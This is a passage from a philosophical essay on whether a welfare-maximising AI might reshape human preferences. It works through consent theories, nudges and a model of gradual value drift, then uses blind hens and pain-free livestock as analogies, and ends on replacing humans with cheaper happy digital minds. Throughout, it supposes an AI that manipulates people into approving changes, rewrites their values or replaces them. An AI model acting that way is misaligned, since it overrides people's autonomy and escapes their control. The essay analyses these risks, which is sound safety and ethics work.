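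He also distinguished adapting from learning. A woman who moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city has probably learned something if she still prefers it after moving back. If her taste reverses every time she moves, she is only adapting. This test would correctly count against a brain implant that makes people content only while it is switched on. But it would also count against an antidepressant if the patient becomes hopeless again after stopping it.

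Other philosophers worry that calling a preference adaptive gives outsiders an excuse to ignore it. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that deprived people who accept bad conditions may still be able to choose for themselves. They may be making the best of poor options, and anyone who wants to help should work out with them what to change. Khader still uses an idea of basic human flourishing to identify which preferences to scrutinize. Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that a preference doesn't count for less merely because it is adaptive. Most people who once wanted to be astronauts lose that desire when they see it won't happen, and we don't consider their later ambitions fake as a result.

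These replies are persuasive about how to treat people whose preferences have already changed. If the family is now happy inland, a rescuer shouldn't force them to feel the old longing again, but that doesn't mean the AI was entitled to remove it.

### Consent given afterwards

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines paternalism roughly as interfering with people's freedom for reasons that concern only their own good. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) quotes a 1972 passage in which Dworkin suggests that later consent limits what parents may do to their children. On this view, parents are betting that the child will eventually see the wisdom of their restrictions.

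Parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later approve. The bet limits what they do only because they can lose it, and they sometimes do, when children grow up and decide that the restrictions were stupid. An AI that creates the approval itself can't lose, so requiring later consent doesn't restrain it.

Rosemary Carter developed Dworkin's suggestion into a general theory and saw this danger. In her thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) argued that consent, given before or after the interference, is the key to justifying paternalism. Consent does not justify the interference if the person interfering obtained it by "warping" the subject's preferences, or if it depends on missing information or a logical error. In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) again based the justification on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent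 Consent*, quotes her conditions, under which later consent could be explicit or a readiness to consent when asked or when given a relevant fact. By Carter's rule, deleting the family's longing would not become acceptable just because they were pleased afterwards.

Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, objects that the later consent doesn't exist yet when someone interferes. The interferer can only predict it, and people change in ways that others can't foresee, whereas their present refusal is certain. This objection is reasonable against a human who claims to know what a friend will one day be thankful for, but weaker against a superintelligence, which might predict people very well even without altering them.

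Someone can also be glad of an intervention without consenting to it. In Chwang's example, a gang knocks out a traveller, who misses a flight on a plane that then explodes. The traveller is glad to have missed the flight but can still think that the gang acted wrongly and demand compensation. Chwang therefore defines later consent as not minding what happened, which means giving up any claim to compensation. An AI following this definition would have to avoid treating people's gladness as consent, but it could presumably make them not mind as easily as it could make them glad.

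Chwang holds that what people thought before being brainwashed counts for more than what they think afterwards. Children raised in a cult have no earlier opinion to appeal to, so he asks instead how their approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas someone pulled back from an unsafe bridge can still think it over and decide whether he minds. Chwang leaves open exactly which causes of approval are legitimate. He also points out that a brainwasher could make people consent in advance, so asking for permission first does not solve the problem.

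The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a similar restriction in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He thought that nothing can make a person's life better unless the person genuinely endorses it. Their endorsement doesn't count if the method used to change them makes them less able to reflect on whether the change was good. He allowed brief compulsion in education if there was good reason to expect genuine endorsement later.

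Later approval may not be necessary. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that pulling someone back from the bridge can be right even if he condemns it afterwards, as long as nobody knew he would object. His objection makes it wrong to interfere again. An AI that followed this rule would have to stop when people complained, but the rule would protect them only if the AI had left them able to complain.

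### Preferences that a policy creates

Governments face a mild form of the problem when they use *nudges*, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein said they aimed to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) acknowledges that this standard is ambiguous. It works well enough when a nudge helps people find what they already wanted or resist a temptation, but it does not settle which nudge to choose if people would be content with either result, or if the nudge itself shapes what they prefer.

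For example, workers might come to prefer whichever of two pension plans their employer enrols them in. With either plan, they would later judge that it had made them better off. Collins quotes Sunstein in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* as saying that nudged people may be happy and possibly grateful even if they didn't want the nudge in advance.

The economist Robert Sugden replied that preferences that depend on the context cannot determine which context to put people in. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of its criterion and would have been less persuasive if it had stuck to one. Sunstein suggested that welfare is the real goal and that people's preferences may not be the best measure of it. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), Sugden objected that this could let nudgers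 pursue their own interests.

An AI could exploit the same gap. If people would approve of a thousand different versions of themselves, the AI can't use their approval to pick one, so it would choose by its own standard. Unlike workers, who can usually switch pension plans if they change their minds, people whose brains an AI has rewritten might never want to switch back.

### Choosing for a self with different values

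Even without an AI, people face choices that change what they care about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that life is wonderful and that no human can understand what it's like. Their enthusiasm may show only that the change makes people like being vampires. Having a child raises a similar difficulty, since parents often come to value things they could not have appreciated before. Paul suggests basing the decision partly on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become.

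Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that one can still choose rationally by taking a weighted average of how one's different selves value each option. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to accept an implant that would make her permanently content. Refusing scores 0 with both selves. The implant scores −10 with her present self and +100 with the self it would create. If the later self has weight *w*, the implant's value is

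−10(1 − *w*) + 100*w*,

which is positive when *w* is above one eleventh, or about 9%. If both selves have equal weight, she should accept.

Pettigrew considers giving less weight to selves who have less in common with the present one. This would help the woman refuse, because the implant would change her so much. But if an AI could make the later self value the implant at +10,000, a weight above a tenth of one percent would be enough to make her accept. The method needs a way to compare the two selves' scores, and an AI that could set one of those scores would have great influence over the result. Giving the later self no weight would remove this influence, but someone deciding whether to become a parent would then have to ignore how they would feel as a parent.

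### Five tests and four cases

The debates suggest five tests for judging a change by approval. One can require approval before the change, after it, at both times, or through a process free of manipulation. One can also ask what an idealised version of the earlier person would have said. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Parfit quotes, described such an ideal as what people would now want if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every option and could fully imagine them.

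Consider four people:

- A six-year-old hates school, but at thirty she is glad that her parents made her go.
- A severely depressed man refuses treatment because he is sure that nothing can help. His doctors treat him anyway, and he recovers and thanks them.
- A woman refuses a contentment implant. An AI implants it anyway, and she is then content with everything, including the implant.
- Another woman goes through a thousand small changes. She approves of each one both before and after it, but she would have rejected the final result if she had seen it at the start.

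| Test | Schooling | Recovery from depression | Contentment implant | Thousand steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before | Fails | Fails | Fails | Each step passes, the whole fails |
| Approval after | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approval at both times | Fails | Fails | Fails | Each step passes, the whole fails |
| Process free of manipulation | Mostly passes | Passes if treatment restores judgment | Fails | Passes if every step is honest |
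| Idealised earlier self | Unclear | Probably passes | Probably fails | Depends on why she would reject the result |

Judging a change by whether the person approves afterward gives the most natural answers for school and depression, but it also permits the implant. Requiring approval beforehand rules out all three. One could appeal to what the depressed man wanted before he fell ill, but the child has no such earlier view, nor does a person whom an AI creates already altered or an animal bred to accept its cage.

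Advance approval is also a poor guide to permanent changes. John Stuart Mill thought that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but in a passage that Dworkin quotes, he makes an exception for irrevocable decisions about the distant future. He trusts people's judgment when it rests on present, personal experience, which someone who volunteers for a lifelong contentment implant doesn't have. Requiring approval both before and after a change would normally catch people who agree to something and later regret it, but it can't do so here because the implant prevents regret.

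Tests based on how a change was made handle the implant better, but the results depend on how strict the tests are. If every change had to work through the person's own reasoning, a patient's recovery on antidepressants would fail along with the implant, because the drug doesn't persuade him by argument. Gerald Dworkin's test is whether the method makes people less able to reflect, and a treatment that restores a man's concentration and ability to imagine a future makes him more able to.

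The idealised self is hard to apply to the child. To foresee and fully imagine adult life, a six-year-old would need much of the knowledge and experience that she gets from growing up. With them, she would practically be the adult whose approval was in doubt. Paul's argument raises a similar problem for adults, because they may be unable to imagine some experiences in advance, however much information they have.

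This test can even override a clear refusal. Phipps-Morgan argues that doctors may give a life-saving blood transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it after careful reflection, because a fully rational person would choose what is best for her welfare and a good life requires a normal lifespan. The patient's imagined consent comes from a theory of welfare she may not share. An AI could reason the same way from its own standard and conclude that an ideally rational woman would have wanted the implant.

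### A thousand small steps

The last case resembles the one Soares raised against Christiano, and a simple model shows how it can happen. A woman's values start at 0 on a line, and she always approves of changes that move them no more than 10 units from their current position. An AI moves them 1 unit at a time.

She easily approves of every step, but after a thousand steps she is 100 times further from her starting point than she would originally have accepted. Asking the version of her from five steps earlier doesn't help, because that version approves too. Asking the original woman would stop the process after ten steps.

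She would have approved of 1,000 steps in the opposite direction just as readily. Her approval therefore limits how fast the AI can change her, but barely limits where she ends up. The AI could search for a sequence of steps she would approve that turns her into the person it finds easiest to satisfy, while she believes that she is choosing each step.

Christiano replied that a helper would notice dislike and try something else. That is a good answer to the contentment implant, because the woman says no. She never shows dislike during the thousand steps, so the reply is weaker there unless the helper also tells her where the steps are likely to lead. A helper with the ordinary respect for autonomy that Christiano described would probably tell her and let her suggest a different direction.

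Soares doubted that this would be enough, because many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if someone gave them the power. Another participant asked why a helper who was worried about ruining an alien's preferences couldn't leave the alien alone. That is sensible for a cautious helper with no plan of its own. An AI that maximises welfare by its own standard would leave people alone only if that standard gave enough weight to their control over their lives.

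The original woman shouldn't necessarily have a veto, though, for the same reason Hibbard didn't want AIs to run the world by people's old values. Many people in 1700 would have been appalled by a society where women vote, but their descendants reached it through changes that people mostly accepted as they happened.

### Growth and capture

The hardest objection to all of these tests is that every upbringing helps produce the child's later approval of it. Chwang notes that almost all successful parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which they later appreciate the restrictions. A useful test has to distinguish growth from capture, because rejecting all approval that the intervention helped to produce would condemn nearly everyone's childhood, and accepting all of it would permit the implant.

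Altered people's approval may or may not be evidence that the change was good for them. One way to judge is to ask how likely they would have been to approve if it had been bad for them. A contentment implant, for example, would make everyone approve whether or not it was good for them. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the implant is good should still put the chance at 50% after hearing a recipient praise it.

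Suppose 90% of adults who had good schooling approve of it, and 60% of those who had bad schooling approve of theirs, because even bad schools teach pupils to accept them. An adult's approval should then raise the observer's estimate that the schooling was good from 50% to 60%. If 90% of patients approve of a treatment that helped and 20% approve of one that didn't, a patient's approval should raise the estimate that the treatment helped from 50% to about 82%. Partial self-validation therefore makes approval of schooling weak evidence that the schooling was good, but approval still counts for something.

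This comparison needs a standard of good and bad that doesn't depend on the later approval. Someone who thinks approval itself makes a change good can't use the comparison and has to accept the implant. The comparison also doesn't settle whose standard to use, so an AI could apply its own.

Another difference is how much people contribute to the change. Phipps-Morgan describes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that parents largely shape a child's character at first, but the child's own contribution grows until the adult is in charge. Parents who care about this respect the child's own leanings as they appear. Schooling at its best makes people more able to reject what they have learned, and many do reject it. The implant takes that ability away immediately. In the thousand steps, one would have to check whether the woman was gaining or losing influence over the next step.

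Both approaches seem right about ordinary parents and teachers, who can't try out millions of versions of a childhood before choosing one. An AI might be able to. It could use only true statements and fair arguments, never bypass anyone's reasoning, and still pick the books, teachers and friends most likely to make a child approve of what it had planned for them. If it could get 99% approval for bad upbringings as well as good ones, an adult's approval would be almost as uninformative as the implanted woman's.

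## Farm animals engineered not to suffer

People face a choice like the AI's when they decide what to do about suffering on farms. They can give hens more room or breed hens that cope better with crowding. Philosophers use the word *disenhancement* for removing a capacity, such as sight or the capacity to suffer, so that an animal fares better in bad conditions. Some philosophers defend it because they care about animals.

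### Blind hens

Hens in large flocks peck out one another's feathers and sometimes kill and eat one another. Farmers commonly cut off part of each chick's beak, without pain relief, to limit the damage. Ahmed Ali, a student at the University of British Columbia, studied hens with a natural mutation called *rc*, which makes them blind from hatching. *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983) compared them with sighted hens at two densities and two flock sizes. Over two months the blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs, and each took about 44 grams less feed a day. They had better feathers and interacted less, and crowding affected their performance less.

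At the higher density each bird had 1,000 square centimetres, a little over one and a half sheets of A4 paper. This is almost twice the minimum that the European Union later set for ordinary battery cages, so the experiment did not test the worst crowding.

Ali thought the blind hens were probably under less stress, but he called the evidence circumstantial. He and a colleague published what appears to be the same experiment in 1985. According to *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014), that paper found no physiological sign that either group was more stressed. It also reported poor fertility, because the blind males had trouble making contact with the hens.

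Later studies were less favourable to blindness. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. Hocking, Haldane and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation*, added a line of birds that can see at hatching but go blind as they grow. Sandøe and colleagues, some of whom worked on these studies, report that blind birds walked in circles, pecked at the air, bumped into furniture and one another, and were worse at staying with the group. Adult hens blind from hatching spent 8% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21% for sighted hens. Blind birds also weighed less from two weeks of age, apparently because they had trouble feeding. In the second study, nearly 30% of the chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4% of the sighted chicks.

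Sandøe and colleagues conclude that blindness is bad for hens. They suggest that the blind hens in the 1985 paper looked well off because the sighted hens they were compared with pecked one another so badly. The sighted hens in the later studies didn't have this problem. Those studies therefore give good evidence that blindness harms hens, but they don't settle whether it harms them more than living in a flock with severe pecking.

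*The Effect of Lack of Visual Input* (2026), a preprint, describes a test of fear in the *rc* line. Chickens often go rigid when someone restrains them, and researchers usually take a longer freeze as a sign of more fear. The preprint reports that blind chickens were harder to put into this state and came out of it sooner. They may have been less afraid, or they may have reacted less because they couldn't see the person holding them.

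### Pain that animals do not mind

The philosopher Adam Shriver proposed removing farm animals' suffering while leaving their senses intact. Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, relies on evidence that pain has two separable parts. One is the sensation, including where it hurts and whether it is sharp or burning. The other is how much one minds it, which depends heavily on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. People with damage to this region say they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant, and patients on morphine say much the same.

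Two experiments on mice suggested that a genetic change could have a similar effect. Feng Wei and colleagues removed two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, which help strengthen connections between cells in the anterior cingulate. The mice reacted normally to a hot surface, but after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the sore paw much less than ordinary mice over the next few hours. When the researchers made up for the missing enzymes by injecting a chemical into the anterior cingulate, the licking returned, which suggests this region was responsible.

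Zhou-Feng Chen's group engineered mice to lack a small protein called P311, and these mice also responded normally to heat and pressure. Ordinary mice learned to avoid a place where they had received formalin, but the altered mice did not. Shriver takes this as a sign that they no longer minded the pain. But avoiding a place also requires learning, so a mouse that suffered without connecting the pain to the place would not avoid it either.

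Shriver accepts that livestock with such a change might be worse at learning to avoid injury. He thinks this would matter little for sows and veal calves kept in pens where they can hardly move. Monsó and Hintze, in *For their own good?*, reply that most farm animals live in large groups, where they need to learn which situations and companions are dangerous. Pain also makes an animal keep its weight off an injured joint while it heals.

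Shriver also warns that the effect might not carry over from mice to pigs and cattle, and that an animal that no longer minded pain might still suffer from fear or depression.

When he wrote, no regulator had approved a genetically modified animal for food. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a fast-growing salmon in 2015 and, in 2025, pigs edited to resist a serious respiratory disease. In 2016 the company Recombinetics reported editing dairy cattle to grow no horns, which would spare calves the painful removal of their horn buds. None of these changes affects how pain feels. Monsó and Hintze mention a project that used genetic modification to prevent chronic pain in animals, but say the technology to remove every unpleasant feeling does not yet exist.

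### The case for changing the animal

Shriver thinks it would be better for people to stop eating factory-farmed meat, or to eat meat grown from cells, than to engineer livestock, but he doesn't expect enough people to become vegetarian. Average meat consumption in the United States rose from 190 pounds a year in 1975, when Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* appeared, to 222 pounds in 2007. Shriver argues that if factory farming is going to continue, it should use animals that suffer less. Meat companies might cooperate, because a genetic change needs no further spending once the animals pass it on to their young. Monsó and Hintze list the philosopher Bob Fischer among others who defend disenhancement to some degree.

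Bernard Rollin, another philosopher on their list, argued that people should let animals fulfil their nature, or *telos*, but he saw no moral problem in changing that nature to make an animal happier, provided that the change did not harm others. In a passage that Sandøe and colleagues quote, he wrote: "Telos is not sacred; what is sacred are the interests that follow from it." His *principle of conservation of welfare* requires engineered animals to be no worse off than their parent stock would be without the engineering, and preferably better off.

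This principle is easier to satisfy when conditions are worse. If caged hens suffer badly, a blind hen that suffers slightly less in the same cage satisfies it, even if a sighted hen would do far better outdoors. The principle rules out engineering that adds to the harm, but gives farmers no reason to improve the cage.

Paul Thompson, who made the blind hens well known among philosophers, called them a conundrum. Leading theories of animal ethics seem to permit breeding them if they suffer less, yet most people feel it would be wrong, and he could not find a good argument for that feeling.

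Sandøe and colleagues think that someone who cares only about welfare can partly explain the feeling. Quick technical solutions to complicated biological problems usually fail, so people have good reason to distrust them. And even if blind hens were an improvement on today's hens, breeding them could be the wrong choice if it delayed a much better solution. Some people similarly oppose cages with perches and nests, even if they think these are the least bad system available, because they want farmers to develop free-range systems in which fewer hens die. Sandøe and colleagues add that the better solution must be likely, not just imaginable. If it isn't likely, and the change reduces suffering, they think the burden of proof falls on those who object.

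### Objections to disenhancement

The veterinary scientist John Webster thinks that people should respect "the pigness of a pig" as well as its welfare. On this view, keeping a sow in a stall where she can't behave normally wrongs her even if she shows no distress. But a hen bred to be blind has a different nature from a sighted hen, so she can fulfil her own nature without seeing. Webster could answer that she should still have the nature of her ancestors, but he would then have to explain why losing it matters when it makes no difference to her or anyone else. Sandøe and colleagues say that nobody who takes this line has really tried to explain that.

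Counting preferences instead of pleasure protects animals even less. If disenhancement removes a preference that the animal would have enjoyed satisfying, a hedonist can object to the lost pleasure, but someone who objects only to frustrated preferences has no grounds to object, because the preference no longer exists. An AI could use the same reasoning to justify deleting a family's longing for the sea.

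Clare Palmer asks whether breeding a blind hen could wrong her at all. The hen could never have existed with sight, because a sighted hen would have been a different hen from a different egg and sperm, so breeding her blind took nothing away from her. A defender of animal rights can condemn what the farmer later does to the hen, but can't easily say that breeding her blind violated her rights. The same reasoning undermines the claim that hens are bred blind for their own good, because no particular hen is better off than she would otherwise have been. Breeders can claim only that there is less suffering in total.

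Palmer's argument doesn't cover an embryo that would otherwise have developed normally. Monsó and Hintze therefore imagine someone editing such an embryo so that it becomes a pig, Wilbur, who can't feel anything unpleasant. They think he would be better off than farmed pigs are now, but worse off than he could be. He might enjoy good experiences less without bad ones for contrast. They also speculate that he might never become completely absorbed in a difficult task, because a task is only challenging if it can cause frustration or worry. Some theories, however, treat good and bad feelings as largely independent.

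They also argue that unpleasant feelings are useful. Fear keeps animals away from danger, boredom keeps them active, and such feelings help them form relationships. Most farm animals have little chance to benefit from these feelings, which Monsó and Hintze consider a reason to improve farms rather than alter the animals. Shriver could agree with all of this and still ask what to do for animals on farms that nobody will improve.

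Thompson suggested that the fault might lie in the character of people who would do this, and spoke of "pride, of arrogance, of coldness and of calculating venality". That description fits a company that blinds hens to save money on housing much better than it fits Shriver. Palmer replies that people could pursue disenhancement with humility and compassion.

Other critics worry about what disenhancement would do to farming. An essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics argues that disenhancement reinforces a culture of exploitation. Arianna Ferrari, who wants to abolish the use of animals, argues that the blind hens pose no real conundrum, since people have to choose between suffering and disenhancement only if they insist on exploiting animals. Shriver himself worries that approving pain-free livestock could lead companies to push for changes that increase profits at the animals' expense,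 and that handlers might become more careless or cruel. He leaves open whether these risks outweigh the benefit. Nobody has measured how much disenhancement would prolong factory farming, so the weight this objection deserves is largely a guess.

### What the public thinks

Ryan and Weary, in *Public attitudes toward the use of technology*, surveyed 747 adults in the United States and Canada around the end of 2019. Each person read about one of three ways to reduce suffering and rated it from 1 (very wrong to do) to 7 (very right to do). The insentient animals in the survey would feel no pain, fear or pleasure.

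| Proposal | Average rating | Thought it would benefit the animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind chickens | 2.5 | 8.6% |
| Insentient farm animals | 2.6 | 22.6% |
| Meat grown from cells | 3.7 | 32.2% |

Blind chickens got a low rating even though the survey described them favourably. Respondents read that blind chickens live much like sighted ones and don't need their beaks cut, but they read nothing about the circling, the collisions or the deaths. Fewer than one in ten thought the chickens would benefit. Strong supporters of animal farming disliked blind chickens and insentient animals more than other people did, so the opposition did not come mainly from critics of farming.

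Some participants accepted the proposals as the lesser evil, often uneasily. Others rejected both the technology and current farming. One wrote, "Animals shouldn't have to change; people and their methods should". Ryan and Weary suggest that future surveys ask people to rate current farming separately, because someone who prefers the new technology may still find both options unacceptable. Their survey doesn't test Shriver's proposal, since the animals he proposes would still be able to feel pleasure.

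In an earlier survey, vegetarians and members of animal-protection groups strongly opposed pain-free animals for laboratory experiments, according to a Practical Ethics post about Shriver's proposal.

### From farm animals to people

Racine's (2017) teaching case, *Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement*, asks whether the arguments for disenhancing animals would also justify disenhancing humans. A farmer who cares a little about hens is in a similar position to an AI that cares a little about humans. Both have some measure of welfare and a limit on the resources they will use to raise it, and neither needs to ask the hens or humans concerned.

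Changing a creature instead of its conditions can be more attractive when there are many creatures to look after for a long time. Suppose better housing costs $1 per hen per year, and developing a strain of hens that doesn't need it costs $50 million once. A company with 10 million hens would save money by developing the strain if it planned more than five years ahead. Similarly, an AI that expected to look after billions of people for millions of years could justify a very large initial effort to make each of them slightly easier to satisfy.

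The debate therefore supports one step in the case for engineered humans. Someone who measures welfare by feelings or satisfied preferences, and who won't spend more on better conditions, can conclude that it is right to change the creature instead. Thoughtful people who wish animals well have reasoned this way, although most people find the conclusion repellent. An AI trained on human judgments might learn this revulsion. But if it turned what it had learned into a consistent theory of welfare, it might discard the revulsion as an intuition that no argument supports.

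Shriver's argument also depends on taking factory farming as given, which he does because he can't stop other people from eating meat. A superintelligence that had taken over would set people's living conditions itself, so it could not defend engineering people not to suffer as the best option in a bad situation that others had created. If it gave people too little, it would be because it preferred to spend the resources on something else.

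Farmers crowd hens because they want eggs. The AI imagined here wants human welfare and needs nothing else from people, so it has no similar reason to keep them in bad conditions. As in the earlier budget model, it would gain little from redesigning people unless it wanted as much welfare as possible. No farmer keeps hens to maximise their happiness, so farming offers no example of an agent with that goal.

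The history of breeding gives little support to the idea that concern for welfare leads the strong to redesign the weak. Blind hens laid more eggs on less feed in Ali's experiment, but as of 2014 Sandøe and colleagues knew of no commercial breeder that had adopted them. Poor fertility and the likely reaction of customers might explain this. Breeders have transformed farm animals for other reasons. Shriver quotes Singer and Jim Mason on turkeys with breasts so large that they can reproduce only through artificial insemination. These turkeys are better evidence for the danger that an AI's other preferences would determine what people become.

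Unlike hens, humans can also object to such changes. Mid-twentieth-century doctors lobotomised tens of thousands of psychiatric patients, often to make them calmer. Many patients lost much of their initiative or could no longer live independently, and most people now condemn the practice. Yet some patients with severe chronic pain have had surgery on the anterior cingulate to make the pain bother them less. A person in unbearable pain can reasonably ask for such an operation, and another person can refuse it. Being able to ask or refuse protects people only if the AI's own standard gives weight to what they say.

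People alive today also have plans that depend on the capacities an AI might remove. A woman writing a novel would lose something if an AI removed her ambition, whereas a hen bred blind never had sight to lose. But Palmer's argument about hens applies equally to humans not yet conceived. An AI could leave everyone now alive as they are and make each new generation a little easier to satisfy, and none of those new people could say that they would otherwise have had a better life. Many of their parents would still object if the AI told them what it was doing.

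## Replacing people with cheaper happy minds

An AI that wanted happiness could also stop keeping humans and make other minds happy instead. If it values happiness wherever it occurs, humans are only one way of producing it, and an inefficient one. They need food, houses and medicine, and much of what their brains do has little to do with being happy. In the budget model, the weight an AI puts on welfare doesn't change how it ranks its methods, so even an AI that barely cared about happiness would prefer minds that produce more of it from the same resources.

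### Three ways to use the same power

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI sets aside 20,000 watts for happiness, enough to power the brains of 1,000 people, leaving aside what their bodies need. Each person has 10 units of happiness a year. The AI could instead run a million simple minds, each using a thousandth of a brain's power and having 1 unit of happiness a year. Or it could run ten huge, ecstatic minds, each using 2,000 watts and having 500 units a year.

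| Use of the power | Minds | Total happiness | Average happiness | Happiness of each original person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing people | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Simple minds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Ecstatic minds | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

An AI that maximises total happiness picks the simple minds, which produce 100 times as much happiness as the people. It would pick them even if they were far less happy. Each uses a thousandth of a brain's power, so the simple minds produce the larger total as long as each has more than 0.01 units of happiness, a thousandth of what a person has.

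An AI that maximises average happiness picks the ecstatic minds, even though they produce half as much total happiness as the people did. It would run one mind instead of ten if that one were slightly happier than the average of the ten.

A per-person standard measures how well each of the original 1,000 people fares, so keeping them ranks first. It doesn't protect them from wireheading or redesign, because both can raise their scores.

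The critical-level views that MacAskill (2025) describes in *Better Futures* are one compromise between these standards. On these views, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive level, and subtracts value if its welfare is below that level. With a level of 2, the people score 8,000, the ecstatic minds 4,980 and the simple minds minus a million. The people rank first at any level between about 1 and 5.

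But this is only because the AI has three options. Suppose it designs a fourth kind of mind that is as happy as a person and runs on 10 watts. The same power supports 2,000 of them, with twice the people's score at any critical level below 10. If the new minds are slightly happier than people, they also have a higher average. An AI that judges outcomes by the welfare of whoever exists, whether it uses the total, the average or a critical level, will replace people once it can build such a mind.

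Philosophers have long used both extremes as objections to adding up welfare. Parfit's *repugnant conclusion* is that, if only total welfare matters, then for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The million simple minds are a mild example of this. Crisp's oyster example applies the same objection to a single life, in which a faint pleasure lasts for an enormous time.

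Nozick's *utility monster* gains so much more from any sacrifice than its victims lose that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. The 2,000 watts that power an ecstatic mind could instead support 100 people with 10 units of happiness each, so the mind would be a utility monster if it had more than 1,000 units. Many philosophers treat such cases as reasons to doubt utilitarianism, but an AI that valued total happiness for its own sake would make the sacrifice.

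### Minds that get more out of resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, and list nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare out of resources than humans do.

| Path | What a digital mind could do |
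| --- | --- |
| Reproductive capacity | Copy itself as fast as someone can build the hardware |
| Cost of living | Live on virtual goods, which take fewer resources than food and houses |
| Subjective speed | Live through thousands of years in one calendar year |
| Hedonic skew | Spend its time in pleasure, without boredom or pain |
| Hedonic range | Feel pleasures too intense for a human brain |
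| Inexpensive preferences | Want only that at least fourteen stars exist |
| Preference strength | Want things more strongly than any human does |
| Objective list goods | Have more knowledge, deeper friendships and a spotless moral record |
| Mind scale | Be much smaller or larger than a human mind, if that is more efficient |

Some of these paths matter on almost any theory of welfare. For example, if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would produce 120 times as many months of life. Whether the other paths matter depends on the theory. Preference strength is among the most doubtful, because we can't tell from choices alone whether one mind wants something more than another does. Multiplying the strength of all of someone's preferences by the same number would change none of their choices.

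An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer designing new minds wouldn't have to keep that imbalance, so those minds could have a wider hedonic range than ours.

Even a list of objective goods offers people little protection from replacement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might reduce to components such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which someone could reproduce more efficiently in digital minds. A list that includes autonomy would stop an AI from overriding people, but wouldn't necessarily give it a reason to create more people.

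The best size for a mind depends on how welfare grows with resources. Suppose a mind that uses power *P* has welfare *P*^*a*. A budget *B* runs *B*/*P* such minds, so total welfare is

*B* × *P*^(*a* − 1).

The total is highest with the smallest possible minds if *a* is below 1, and with one giant mind if *a* is above 1. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship changed at about the size of a human brain, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a somewhat unlikely coincidence. They say it might arise more naturally if the idea of well-being is based on human experience.

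Even if the human brain were the ideal size for producing awareness or happiness, its structure probably wouldn't be ideal. Much of the cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people. An AI designing minds only for awareness or happiness could leave out the parts that process images.

Shulman and Bostrom also note that many theories of consciousness, when stated precisely enough to apply to computers, seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. An AI that adopted one of these theories might use minds far smaller than the ones in the example. If the theory were wrong, the AI would replace people with machines that felt nothing.

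*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the original paper seems to conflate two claims: that a single digital mind could get more from resources than any human, and that digital minds could outweigh humans by number. Fast copying supports only the second. The difference doesn't matter to an AI that maximises a total, but it does under other rules. If the AI gave every mind an equal share, one utility monster would get no more than anyone else, while a trillion modest minds could reduce each human's share to less than a human needs to live.

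Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise rather than replacement, with 99.99% of resources going to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They guess that this is at least 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective, and it is about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who cares only about total welfare. If the resources were the Sun's output, the human share would be over 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

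But an AI that strictly maximises the total would take the last 0.01%. The compromise appeals to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, or who has to bargain with people who disagree.

An AI could also compromise by giving diminishing value to the welfare of each group, as one recent proposal in population ethics does. In the example, the simple minds produce 100 times as much happiness per watt as people. If the AI adds the square root of the humans' total happiness to the square root of the simple minds' total, it does best by giving humans about 1% of the power. If it adds logarithms instead, it gives them half. With 20,000 watts, 1% would support only ten of the original thousand people, but 1% of the power available to a superintelligence would be plenty. This compromise requires treating humans as a separate group, which an AI that valued only happiness would have no reason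 to do.

### Matter arranged for pleasure

If pleasure is all that counts, a mind that also thinks about other things may be wasteful. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, defined *hedonium* as computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and *dolorium* as its counterpart for pain. Life on Earth uses a minute fraction of the Sun's energy, and animals' nervous systems use only a fraction of that. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and used a significant share of its resources for either material, the pleasure and pain of all humans and animals would be a negligible part of the total.

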